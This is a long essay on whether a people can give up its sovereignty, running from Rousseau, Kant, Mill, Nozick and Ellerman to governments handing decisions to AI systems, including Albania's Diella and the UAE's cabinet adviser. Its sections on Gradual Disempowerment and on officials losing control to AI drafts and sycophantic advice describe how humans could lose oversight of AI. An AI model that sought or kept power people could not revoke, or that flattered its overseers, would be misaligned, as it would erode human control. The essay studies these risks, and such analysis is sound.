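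Rousseau therefore had to guess what he was answering. In *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764), which Rousseau Online reproduces in French, he compared himself to a man whose judges convict him of murder but will not say whom he killed, or where, or when. He replied that he could hardly have meant to destroy every government, since he had taken Geneva's constitution as his model and preferred it to all others. He added that only Geneva had burned the book. The publisher of *The Social Contract and Other Later Political Writings* states that France also condemned the book, but Rousseau wrote that the French merely kept out the Dutch edition for a while and then pirated it.

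This defense shows that Rousseau did not want to overthrow governments. It doesn't answer Tronchin, whose reading was largely accurate, since Rousseau had written that a people may appoint and remove its officers at will. But Tronchin had not shown that this power ruins a government, and a people can keep a government for decades even if it may dismiss it at any time.

In the *Letters*, Rousseau also made an argument that he had not put so clearly in 1762. He thought a man's own free promise is the surest basis for an obligation. But he argued that a promise gets its force from liberty, and liberty exists only under natural law, so no promise can override natural law, just as no private contract can override the law of the land. Consent therefore cannot make every agreement valid. Grotius could have accepted this principle but denied that a people breaks natural law when it submits to a king.

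In the seventh letter, Rousseau described how a people can lose its power without promising it away. At first the people makes its decisions and carries them out itself, but this is inconvenient, so it gives particular tasks to a few members, who report back and become ordinary citizens again. The tasks become frequent and then permanent. A body that is always acting cannot account for everything it does, so it accounts only for the main things, and eventually for nothing. Meanwhile the people does nothing, and everyone presumes that it still wills today what it willed yesterday.

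Rousseau's example was Geneva's courts. Citizens had a right to a trial under the syndics, the chief magistrates they elected. The council began with courts for minor matters and put a syndic in charge. Sometimes it substituted a former syndic, and then an ordinary councillor, and nobody took notice. Once this was customary, the council did the same in criminal cases and told citizens who protested that it was following precedent.

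This account is a problem for the silence clause, which also takes a people's inaction as consent. Rousseau could say that Geneva's citizens were not free to object, because only the magistrates could call them together. But by his own account the council also succeeded because each change looked too small to be worth a quarrel, and citizens who resisted small changes came to be seen as restless. A people may therefore lose its power gradually even if it is free to object to each change.

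### Kant on the next generation

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a body of clergy has no right to swear to keep one creed for ever and so become permanent guardians of the people's beliefs. In his view, such an agreement is void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirm it, and later generations may reject it, because one age has no right to prevent the next from correcting errors and adding to its knowledge.

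Rousseau's argument about children implied that the tanner's daughter was free of the miller, but not that the tanner himself was. Kant's argument applies to the tanner as well. Kant held that a man may postpone his own enlightenment for a time, but may not renounce it, either for himself or for later generations.

In this essay, Kant protected judgment more than action. He wrote that an officer must carry out an order while on duty, though he may publish criticisms of it as a scholar, and that a citizen must pay his taxes even if he argues in print that they are unjust. By Kant's reasoning, the villagers may not promise that they will never question how the miller runs the well. Kant does not settle how much obedience they may promise him while they go on arguing.

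Kant came closer to Rousseau in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He argued that a contract in which a man gave up all his freedom to another would be void, because the man would stop being a person and only a person can have a duty to keep a contract. Rousseau had similarly argued that a people which promises simply to obey dissolves itself, leaving nobody to keep the promise.

Grotius could reply that in his milder slavery the slave remains a person, but Kant had a further argument that does apply to it. He allowed a man to hire himself out for work of a definite kind and amount. If the amount is left open, he argued, the master can use up the servant's strength until the servant dies or despairs, and the servant has in effect given himself away as property. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024), a history of the phrase "voluntary slavery", groups Kant with Locke because both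 thought that nobody can sign away his life. That reason fits Kant's argument about exhaustion better than his argument about persons, which would hold even against a master who never overworked anybody.

Pufendorf limited the work a master should demand, but this does not answer the objection, because the master decided how much was too much. The objection also applies fairly well to a king who may raise any tax and conscript any number of men.

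Yet Kant denied that a people has a right of revolution, however badly its ruler behaves. He argued that if a law permitted the people to resist the highest authority, that authority would not be the highest, and nobody could judge between the people and the ruler. Grotius and Hobbes had made the same argument, but Kant did not base the duty to obey on a promise. He thought that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to live under common laws, and that rebellion destroys the only authority that can supply them. He also held that if a revolution succeeds, the people must obey the new rulers.

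Rousseau assumed that subjects owe their ruler nothing without a valid agreement. If Kant is right, the villagers may have to obey the miller even if their promise to him is void. This doesn't save Grotius's argument, which based the king's right on the people's gift. But proving the gift void would not by itself prove that the people may take back its power. To prove that, Rousseau also needs his claim that the assembled people is always the sovereign.

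### Mill on evidence of consent

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended the rule that no court should enforce a man's sale of himself into slavery.

Mill argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a man be "free not to be free". He held that society should leave people alone in their own affairs because a man's free choice of something is evidence that it is good for him, or at least bearable. A man who stays in a hard job that he could leave gives fresh evidence of this every day. But a man who has sold himself into slavery gave such evidence only on the day of the sale, and his staying afterward is not evidence because he cannot leave.

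Mill's argument is more modest than Rousseau's, and easier to defend, in that it does not assume that someone who sells himself into slavery is mad or that the sale is impossible. On Mill's view, the courts should refuse to hold the seller to the agreement even if it was a good bargain.

Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery also applies, to some degree, to every lasting commitment. A sailor who signs on for two years may hate the ship by the second month, and his still being aboard in the mid-Atlantic is no evidence that he likes it. Mill acknowledged that his reasons apply well beyond slavery, and wrote that perhaps only contracts about money or money's worth should allow no freedom to withdraw. He added that someone who withdraws may owe something to those who have relied on him. So his argument gives reasons to be more suspicious of a contract the more of a life it covers,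 but it doesn't show at what point a contract becomes void.

Mill's argument extends fairly easily to peoples. Villagers who vote every spring on whether the miller should rule them give fresh evidence each time that they can bear him, but they would stop giving it if they made him king for ever. Mill did not extend the argument to every people, however. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* he accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement, and he had spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Nothing in the argument about evidence supports this exception, because an Indian who put up with a government he could not remove gave no better evidence of being content with it than a slave does.

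### Nozick and the company that owns everyone

The American philosopher Robert Nozick agreed with Grotius that an individual may give up his own liberty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether a free system would allow a man to sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." He added that it would also let a man bind himself permanently never to do so, and that nobody may make such choices for someone else. He would therefore have agreed with Rousseau that people who vote to submit to a ruler cannot give up the liberty of those who vote against it or of children born later.

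Nozick gave little argument for letting a man sell himself into slavery, but it follows from his view of rights. If a man's rights over himself belong to him, he may waive them, and a law that stops him treats him as a child. The power to bind oneself is also useful. Suppose the tanner's daughter needs an operation he cannot afford, and the miller will pay for it in return for a lifetime's service. The miller won't pay if the tanner may walk away the next morning, so if a court refuses to enforce such sales, the tanner stays free but his daughter goes untreated. Replying that somebody else ought to pay for the operation changes the case, and Mill has no quick answer to the original one.

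Some economists have reasoned the same way. Ellerman reports that Carl Christ told the US Congress that private property and free contract will allocate resources best only if people may sell or mortgage their own persons. Ellerman also notes in *Inalienable Rights* that six American states had laws in the decade before the Civil War that let free Black people choose masters and become slaves. Louisiana passed its law in 1859, the same year Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave. Consent given under threat of expulsion is weak evidence of what anyone would freely choose, though Nozick could object to such pressure and keep his principle.

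Murray Rothbard, a libertarian like Nozick, rejected the principle too. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* quotes his argument that a man who obeys willingly is not yet a slave, and that once he changes his mind and his master holds him by force, his slavery is no longer voluntary. This is true, but a debtor who changes his mind also pays unwillingly, and few people think courts should excuse him from paying. Rothbard therefore needed to show a relevant difference between a man's money and his will.

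Nozick's best-known remarks on the subject are a story about a whole people. Everyone begins by owning himself. To raise money, people sell shares in themselves, one right at a time. A man might sell the right to decide what trade he follows, what drugs he takes, how much of his income goes to causes he dislikes, or whom he must fight. After much trading, each person owns one share in every person, himself included, and the shareholders decide at general meetings how everyone is to live. Nozick called this ownership of the people by the people. The result is a democratic state with very wide powers, to which everyone has consented.

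The result is close to Rousseau's act of association. In a village of fifty-five, the tanner ends up owning one fifty-fifth of himself and of each of his fifty-four neighbors. The fractions add up to one whole person, so Rousseau could say that the tanner has gained an equivalent for all he gave. But he used to choose his own trade, and now he has one vote in fifty-five on it. Nozick's story suggests that a man who gives himself to everybody has still given himself away. If consent makes that gift valid, it is hard to see why consent cannot also make his sale of himself to the miller valid.

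Nozick argued the point further with a second story, in which you are a slave whose condition improves by stages. Your cruel master becomes kind, then lets his slaves work in the city if they hand over three-sevenths of their wages. Later he gives his powers to his ten thousand other slaves, who decide together what all of you may do. They let you speak at their meetings, then let you vote when they are tied, and finally count your vote along with theirs. Nozick asked which of these steps made you stop being a slave.

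Rousseau's best reply is that the ten thousand can still give orders to a named individual, which his assembly is not allowed to do. A determined majority could find a way around that rule, though.

The story about shares also supports Rousseau on one point. If the villagers may sell their shares as freely as they bought them, the miller can buy twenty-eight of the fifty-five shares in each person and own a majority of the shares in everyone. To remain a company of equals that governs itself, even a people formed through free sales would have to forbid anyone to sell his vote. Nozick could answer that a people need not keep governing itself.

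### Ellerman's shovel

David Ellerman thinks that modern writers on both sides are wrong to focus on whether people consented, since the defenders of absolute kings had said for centuries that they did. A Roman lawbook stated that the Roman people had yielded all its power to the emperor. Medieval lawyers took this as an act of consent but disagreed about what kind. Some thought the people had alienated its power permanently. Others, including the Italian writers Marsilius of Padua and Bartolus, thought it had granted only the use of that power and could dismiss its ruler. Ellerman therefore asks what is wrong with permanently alienating power by contract, even when everyone has freely signed.

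His answer runs as follows:

1. If I hire out my shovel, the other person decides how to use it and is responsible for what he does with it. The transfer really takes place.
2. If I hire out or sell myself, I still have to decide to carry out each order, and I share the responsibility for the result.
3. So the most I can do is agree to cooperate. I cannot hand over my decisions and my responsibility as I hand over a shovel.
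4. A contract that gives me the legal position of a shovel promises something that cannot happen. The law only pretends that it has happened, by counting my obedience as performance.

Ellerman traces the idea to the Reformation, when Martin Luther wrote that nobody can believe or disbelieve on another man's behalf. Spinoza made it a political argument in 1670 by saying that a man cannot give up his right to judge for himself, even with his consent. Francis Hutcheson, a Scottish philosopher whose main work came out in 1755, used it to define unalienable rights as those that nobody can effectively transfer, or whose transfer would do no good.

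Ellerman's favorite example is the hired criminal. Suppose a miller pays a tanner to burn down a cooper's shed and tells him which door to use, how much oil to bring and when to come. A court will convict both men, even though the miller planned everything. If the miller had only rented the tanner's shovel to break down the door, without saying why he wanted it, the tanner would be innocent. An Alabama court recognized before the Civil War that slaves were also responsible for their crimes. It held that they were persons when they committed crimes, because they were rational beings, but things in civil matters. Committing a crime does not make someone a rational being, so the slaves must have been rational beings all along.

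The case is good evidence for the second and third steps. It shows that detailed orders do not make a man into a tool, and that judges know this even in a country that treats men as property. The exception is a man who doesn't know what he is doing. If the tanner delivers a sealed jar with no idea that it holds poison, the miller alone is guilty of the poisoning, but the responsibility shifts because of the miller's lie, not the contract.

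The fourth step is much more doubtful. A singer who agrees to sing whatever the conductor chooses gives him a right to direct her, although she still does the singing. Pufendorf's servant likewise transfers a right to direct his strength. Neither has promised anything impossible, such as to stop thinking or to stop being responsible.

Ellerman expected this objection. He replied that the test is who owns the results, whatever the contract says. When the tanner and the miller grind corn together, both are in fact responsible for the flour. Legally, however, the miller owns all the flour and owes for all the grain, while the tanner has the same position as the man who rented out the millstones. Ellerman thinks legal responsibility ought to follow actual responsibility. He can use this attractive moral principle to argue that the contract is unjust and should not bind anyone, but that is different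 from showing that no such transfer can occur.

Ellerman argues that people can no more hand over their decisions for eight hours than for a lifetime. He concludes that the ordinary employment contract is invalid and that the people who work in a firm should be its members. Many readers will take this conclusion as a sign that the argument is flawed, and Hutcheson had listed a man's labor among the things he can transfer. Unlike someone bound for life, an employee may resign, but Ellerman denies that this matters, because his concern is the rights people have within the arrangement.

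This is why Ellerman and Rousseau can disagree about particular cases. Ellerman usually distinguishes delegation from alienation by asking in whose name the superior acts. An employer acts in his own name, so for Ellerman the worker has alienated something, even if he can quit. Hobbes's king is a hard case for this test because Hobbes called him the representative of his subjects and the actor of their will, yet they can never dismiss him. Ellerman still rightly counts Hobbes's covenant as alienation, but the reason has to be that the subjects cannot take their power back.

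One of Ellerman's examples of an alienating contract is marriage under old English law, in which a wife's legal person was absorbed into her husband's and she could own property and make contracts only in his name. Grotius had used the wife as his example of someone who chooses a superior she cannot remove. Most modern democracies abolished this kind of marriage in the later nineteenth century, so Grotius's example now shows only that such a choice binds for as long as the law says it does.

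### Transfers one can always take back

In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, a proposal in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) describe a third option for a legislator besides enforcing the sale or forbidding it, the two choices in the dispute between Mill and Nozick. The law protects most of what people own by a property rule, which lets them sell it, and forbids the sale of a few things, such as organs and most constitutional rights. Under the intermediate rule, a person may transfer what she has but keeps an inalienable right to revoke the transfer later without penalty. They point out that the law already treats a few entitlements this way and argue that it should do so more often. A volunteer in a medical trial is in roughly this position, since she may let the doctors test a drug on her and may stop at any time.

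In the terms of the older dispute, this rule turns every alienation into a delegation, which is very nearly what Rousseau wanted for governments. Under the rule, a people can hand over a great deal of power and still be free, because it keeps the right to take that power back, the only thing it may not transfer.

It does nothing for the tanner whose daughter needs the operation, as Nozick's side would point out, since nobody will pay for a lifetime of service that may end tomorrow. Nor will the miller spend his savings on a new channel for the village if he may lose his office on Sunday and get nothing. Mill's exception for money helps with the miller's problem, because the village can bind itself to repay what he spent without binding itself to keep him. But a very large repayment would amount to the penalty that Porat and Sugarman want to rule out.

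A people also finds it harder to withdraw than a person does. The volunteer only has to tell the doctor she is leaving, but a people has to meet, and somebody has to call the meeting. Geneva's citizens had never legally lost the right, but by Rousseau's account their assembly met for only about four hours a year.

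## What AI systems have been given to decide by December 2026

In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania announced that an AI system would join his cabinet and take charge of government contracts. Three months earlier, the United Arab Emirates had said that an AI system would advise its cabinet. Several people had already stood for election promising to do what a chatbot told them. Most transfers of decisions to software get much less attention, as when a welfare office starts using a program to work out who owes it money.

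In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that software performs acts of government when it allocates benefits, handles immigration claims or assesses criminal risk. They write that American authorities routinely deploy such systems without a legislative vote, public debate or consent. If they are right, most of the power that software now has did not come from any decision by a people.

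### From advice to final decisions

In the most limited arrangement, an AI system gives advice that an official may ignore. COMPAS, for example, is a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider the score when sentencing but could not treat it as decisive.

Advice can be hard to ignore, however. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a program that the Dutch tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The program treated facts such as dual nationality as signs of risk, and the authority pursued high-scoring families for debts. Officers had the power to review each file, but in practice a high score created a presumption of guilt that families could not overcome. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice.

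Other decisions stand unless someone objects. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt, which compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six appeared to have earned income while on benefits, and received a demand for repayment. The recipient had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. In 2020 the government agreed to repay more than A$700 million. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI in the modern sense, but an AI system could also make decisions that stand unless someone objects.

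The clearest examples of decisions with no appeal come from sport. Since 2025, cameras and software have replaced the line judges at Wimbledon, and players cannot challenge their calls. In one match that July, an operator had switched off part of the system by mistake, so it failed to call a ball that landed out. The umpire had the point replayed, and the player who should have won the point lost the game. She could not appeal, but the club could still bring back the line judges the following summer. A decision can therefore be final for the person it affects even though the body that set up the system can withdraw the system's power at any time.

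None of these arrangements is permanent. The nearest well-known attempt at an arrangement that nobody could withdraw did not involve AI. In 2016 thousands of investors put about $150 million worth of a digital currency into a fund called The DAO, which ran on a program that no manager could stop. Under its terms, the code overrode any written description of it. In June someone used a flaw in the code to drain about a third of the money. In July most users of the currency switched to a new version of its shared ledger that returned the investors' money, while a minority kept using the old one. The arrangement had lasted less than three months. The majority could undo it because the program ran on their own computers, which would not be true of a system that ran on a government's computers.

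### Albania's minister

Albania's system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet on 11 September. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his promise that Diella would oversee all public contracts and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Several former ministers were in prison or on trial at the time.

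Diella's legal position is much weaker than its title suggests. According to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, the president's decree appointing Rama also made him responsible for setting up and running the AI ministry. Diella was not among the sixteen ministers the president then named. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the Albanian constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person.

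On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. The avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The governing Socialists voted for the new cabinet without them. Diella was not on the president's list, so the vote did not make it a minister in the constitutional sense.

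Diella's role is harder to establish. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions, and quoted an information technology specialist who called it "just a chatbot". Charter 97 (2026) cites a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations, which credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That seems doubtful, because IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as planned in August 2026. The government had said Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

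The economy minister has since set a target of making AI part of procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November 2026 24 Orë's *Rama* reported that Rama was aiming for a procurement process run entirely by AI, and Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* quoted him as saying that everything goes through Diella. He was probably describing how the new system will work once it is running, since the minister's target was still months away. A second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella in that system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

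The decree makes Rama responsible for Diella's functioning, so he can presumably withdraw whatever power it has, and parliament can remove him. Other people could also stop or alter Diella. A government body, the National Agency for Information Society, built it using OpenAI models that Microsoft supplies. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group, although IntelliNews notes that the contracts did not include Diella's development. Someone could bribe the people who maintain Diella, even if Rama is right that nobody can bribe a program.

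### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, approved a new office that would use AI to compare the country's laws with court judgments and data on public services, and then suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. In June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies.

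Both arrangements are advisory by their terms. The rulers still make the laws and can stop consulting the system whenever they like. Emirati citizens had no vote on either plan and cannot withdraw them. A limited body of voters elects half of the forty members of the Federal National Council, but the council can only advise. If the rulers began to accept every amendment the system suggested, citizens would have about as much power to object as before.

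### Candidates and voters

Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reports that people have promoted AI as a replacement for politicians since at least 2017. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, in western Tokyo, with a robot on his posters and a promise to let AI guide policy. He came third with about 4,000 votes. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott won 179 votes in Brighton standing as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would collect voters' views and turn them into policies.

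Victor Miller went further the same year, running for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to let VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology, make all the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter may hold office, and the ballot carried Miller's own name. OpenAI said it had taken action against the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller received 327 votes.

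In all three cases, the person who would have taken office was human. If Miller had won, he could have overruled VIC on his first day, breaking his promise but not the law. Voters could also have replaced him at the next election.

Surveys have found more support for the idea than these results suggest. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI system that had access to their data. Of the European respondents, 51 percent were in favor. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, but 69 percent of British respondents and 60 percent of American respondents were against. The survey had only about 250 respondents per country, so the national figures could easily be wrong by six percentage points.

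In 2019, the same university asked Europeans about letting AI make important decisions on running their country, and only a quarter were in favor. The two surveys covered different countries and used different wording, so they do not show that support doubled in two years. Both took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and opinion may have changed a good deal since. Neither question covered whether the public could take the power back, and someone who would give an algorithm a few seats in parliament for one term might well refuse to give it all of them forever.

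### Whether people can take a power back in practice

Governments have withdrawn automated systems, sometimes within days. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades for exams that the pandemic had cancelled. The model lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades teachers had proposed. Students all received their results on the same morning and protested together, and the government dropped the model four days later.

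Robodebt lasted about four years. Its victims received their letters at different times, and each could easily assume the mistake was in their own records. They had a right to object, as the students did, but it took them much longer to find out that others had the same complaint.

Niu is more concerned with officials than with the people they govern. In his account, officials can keep the formal right to decide while practical control passes to whoever prepares the decision. He takes his model from imperial China, where it happened in three ways:

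- Under the Qin dynasty, the minister Zhao Gao presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later punished the officials who had called it a deer, and others became afraid to tell the emperor the truth.
- Under the Tang, court eunuchs who carried messages came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision.
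- Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject any draft, but he had so many to read that he usually approved them.

Niu thinks AI systems can do the same things without intending to. Developers train chatbots partly on what human raters prefer, which can teach them to agree with users. A search tool determines which documents an official reads. A well-written draft is easier to approve than to check, since checking it properly means redoing most of the work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York court case, a lawyer submitted a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Fear of blame also pushes officials to follow the system, because they can point to it if the decision is wrong but must answer for the mistake themselves if they overrule it.

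This is a plausible description of how advice turns into decisions, but Niu's statistical evidence for it is weak. For each year from 2016 to 2024, he compared how far ten rich democracies had moved their public services online with whether a public database recorded any AI failure in each country. In his main model, a rise of a tenth of the online services scale goes with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure. That result uses 80 observations and is significant only at the 10 percent level. A second model's result is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but that model can use only six of the countries.

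Niu suggests that governments which rely more on digital systems may deal with failures internally, without the public hearing of them. He admits that these governments may instead have fewer failures. The database depends largely on press reports, and his measure of online services does not show whether officials use AI to make decisions. The figures so far fit his theory but do not test whether any official has lost control. The Dutch and Australian cases are better evidence for the theory.

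*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between authority and ability. A regulator can order a company to make its system transparent and still be unable to tell whether the company has done so. The paper also points out that many poorer states depend on digital infrastructure they do not control. As a remedy, it proposes a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable AI systems become. This would ensure somebody could be blamed, but Niu's overworked official is already answerable for decisions he barely makes. He would also need enough time and knowledge to reject a draft.

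### Losing power without a decision

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published in January 2025, describes how a whole population could lose control of its state without anyone choosing that outcome. It starts from the observation that states need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices, and are vulnerable to strikes and revolts. This gives citizens some influence even where their legal rights are poor.

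The paper's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, and companies and governments replace people with them.
2. The state gets more of its revenue from AI businesses and less from wages. It can also run its offices, and eventually its police and army, with fewer people.
3. It then loses less by ignoring its citizens, so their influence declines even if the constitution stays the same.
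4. A state or company that keeps people in these roles for their own sake falls behind its competitors, so few can afford to stop.

Rousseau mocked the idea that a king feeds his subjects, since they feed him. Kulveit and his colleagues worry about what happens when a ruler no longer depends on his subjects for his living. Oil states are a partial comparison, because a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with its taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a state's money does not by itself determine how it treats its people.

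Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied online that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user wants. Roughly, people with capable and loyal AI advisers could use them to foresee the danger and prevent it. This is a serious objection to the claim that people would lose power unawares, but it is less convincing against the fourth step. Suppose every workshop owner in a town learns from his adviser that replacing workers will leave the townspeople with less influence. An owner who keeps his workers will still lose customers to those who don't, unless the town can agree on a rule for everybody.

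Another objection is that states also listen to people whose work they do not need. Pensioners seldom work or fight, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* would have to answer that votes count only while somebody enforces the result, and that enforcement has so far depended on soldiers and officials who are themselves citizens. Nobody has yet been able to test that claim on a state that could do without such soldiers and officials. The paper is an argument about what may happen, and neither Albania nor the Emirates is close to what it describes.

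### What developers say about irrevocable power

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for Claude that sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people come to trust them, but it regards giving them high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much larger step. It wants people to treat such decisions with extreme caution and, wherever possible, to avoid making them now. It also asks Claude to refuse power it should not have, and to cooperate when people with the proper authority revoke power it does have.

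OpenAI's commitment is more general. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, states that humanity should control how AI is used.

These statements of intent by companies that sell AI systems to governments do not bind the governments. Anthropic's wording also allows for exceptions and a later change of mind. Still, the company recognizes in its document that people might make an irrevocable grant by accident. If a ministry lets an AI system evaluate its tenders and then dismisses the officials who used to do it, the ministry keeps the right to switch the system off but has nobody left to do the work.

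## Whether the argument covers a decision to obey AI systems

None of the governments and candidates that had handed decisions to software by December 2026 had asked a people to promise it obedience, so an invented case has to serve as the test. A small country holds a referendum on whether an AI system should govern it, and 60 percent of the voters say yes. The ballot paper could have offered them any of four arrangements:

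1. The system drafts laws, and the citizens vote on each one.
2. The system issues orders, which stand unless the citizens repeal them.
3. The system issues orders, and for thirty years the citizens may neither repeal them nor dismiss the system.
4. The system issues orders, and the citizens may never repeal them or dismiss the system.

### Drafts for the people to enact

Rousseau came close to describing the first arrangement. In "The Legislator" (*The Social Contract*, Book II, chapter 7, online at Standard Ebooks), he wrote that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that saw every human passion and felt none. Its happiness would not depend on ours, but it would have to be willing to look after ours. He concluded that "it would take gods to give men laws." He then turned to the nearest human substitutes, such as Lycurgus, who gave up his throne before he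 gave his country its laws.

Rousseau gave the person who drafts the laws no right to enact them, however wise that person may be. That right belongs to the people, which "cannot, even if it wishes, deprive itself of this incommunicable right". Even the decemvirs told the Romans that their proposals could not become law without the people's consent. So under the first arrangement, the country keeps its sovereignty even if the system writes every law.

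The voters may still approve the drafts for poor reasons. Rousseau thought ordinary people could not follow a great legislator's reasoning, and he admired the founders who got around this by crediting their laws to the gods. A citizen who votes for whatever an AI system proposes because it is much cleverer than he is behaves much like those ancient peoples, so Rousseau would have difficulty objecting. The vote is still worth having, because the citizen can change his mind when a law puts him out of work.

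Rousseau makes a better objection in his chapter on whether the general will can err. He wanted each citizen to "think only his own thoughts", because when people vote in blocs there are only as many votes as there are blocs. If most of the country asks the same system how to vote on its own drafts, a million ballots may reflect little more judgment than one. Rousseau's second-best remedy for factions was to have many of them and keep them equal, which here would mean having many independent advisers.

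One could also leave out the vote and have the system work out what the people want. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews a single citizen and then decides the election for everyone. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) retells the story and describes tools that do a small part of what Multivac does. On platforms such as Pol.is, people write opinions and rate one another's, and the software picks out statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In newer versions, a language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them.

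Revel and Pénigaud think a people should treat such results as guidance, not as a binding decision. They argue that no collective will exists apart from the methods we use to find it, so every summary reflects its designers' choices. Rousseau could not give this reason, because he thought the general will exists whether or not anyone finds it. But he could say that even a correct prediction of how people would vote does not bind them as a vote does.

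### Orders that stand unless repealed

The second arrangement depends on the silence clause. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare five theories of the social contract with the way governments now use AI. They read Rousseau as rejecting tacit consent, so that citizens consent by voting on laws and not merely by failing to object. This is right about laws, but Rousseau did count silence as consent to a ruler's commands. On this distinction, the system may set next winter's bus timetable and take silence as approval, but the citizens have to vote on the tax code.

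A machine can also issue far more orders than a king. At 400 a week, it would issue 20,800 a year. If a country held four votes a year, with five questions in each, its citizens could decide on twenty of those orders. They would be silent about the other 20,780, mostly because they had never heard of them, and people are not free to oppose orders they don't know about.

The regular votes Rousseau proposed on whether to keep the government would protect a people's liberty better than a right to repeal each order. A country that votes every year on whether to keep an AI system has only delegated its power, however many orders the system issues between votes.

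Chung and Schiff suggest letting citizens review and challenge new rules in an AI tax system before the rules take effect, which would make silence better evidence of consent. They also suggest surveys that track whether people believe a system is fair. Surveys are useful for finding mistakes, but they can't take the place of consent. The slaves Rousseau describes had lost even the wish to escape, so they would presumably have said they were satisfied if surveyed.

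### Thirty years, or for ever

Under the third arrangement, some citizens will spend years of adulthood under a system they had no chance to vote on. Suppose the voting age is 18, nobody lives past 79, and the country has equal numbers of people at each age from 18 to 79. Thirty years after the vote, everyone aged 18 to 47 will have missed it because they were under 18 or not yet born. They make up 30 of the 62 age groups, or 48 percent of adults.

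Assume also that 60 percent of every age group voted yes. The number of adults who agreed to the system then falls as follows:

| Years since the vote | Adults who never voted on the grant | Adults who voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 55% |
| 11 | 18% | 49% |
| 30 | 48% | 31% |
| 62 | 100% | 0% |

After eleven years, the people who voted for the system are a minority of adults, and the ban on repeal has nineteen years left.

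We can't tell from these figures how long a ban is too long. At the end of a five-year parliament, 8 percent of adults have also had no say in electing it, though they can vote in the election that follows. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed a limit. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law should lapse after that time. In the invented country, where people live longer, the same rule would allow 31 years, so the third arrangement would be within the limit by a year.

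Rousseau would not have accepted Jefferson's rule, because he denied that a people can make itself a law it may not break. On his view, the clause forbidding repeal is void, and citizens who regret the grant in its third year may repeal it. But the third arrangement probably does not dissolve the people. Hobbes asked whether a people had fixed its next meeting before it went home, and this one has. Rousseau thought Poland could live under an absolute king and recover its rights when the king died. The grant would last thirty years, which is long for a reign but not unheard of.

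Under the fourth arrangement, the citizens promise simply to obey. After 62 years, nobody who voted for the AI system is alive, but it still governs. This arrangement is the clearest case for Rousseau's 1762 argument, provided that the argument's premises, several of which were about kings, still hold when the ruler is a machine.

### Premises about the ruler

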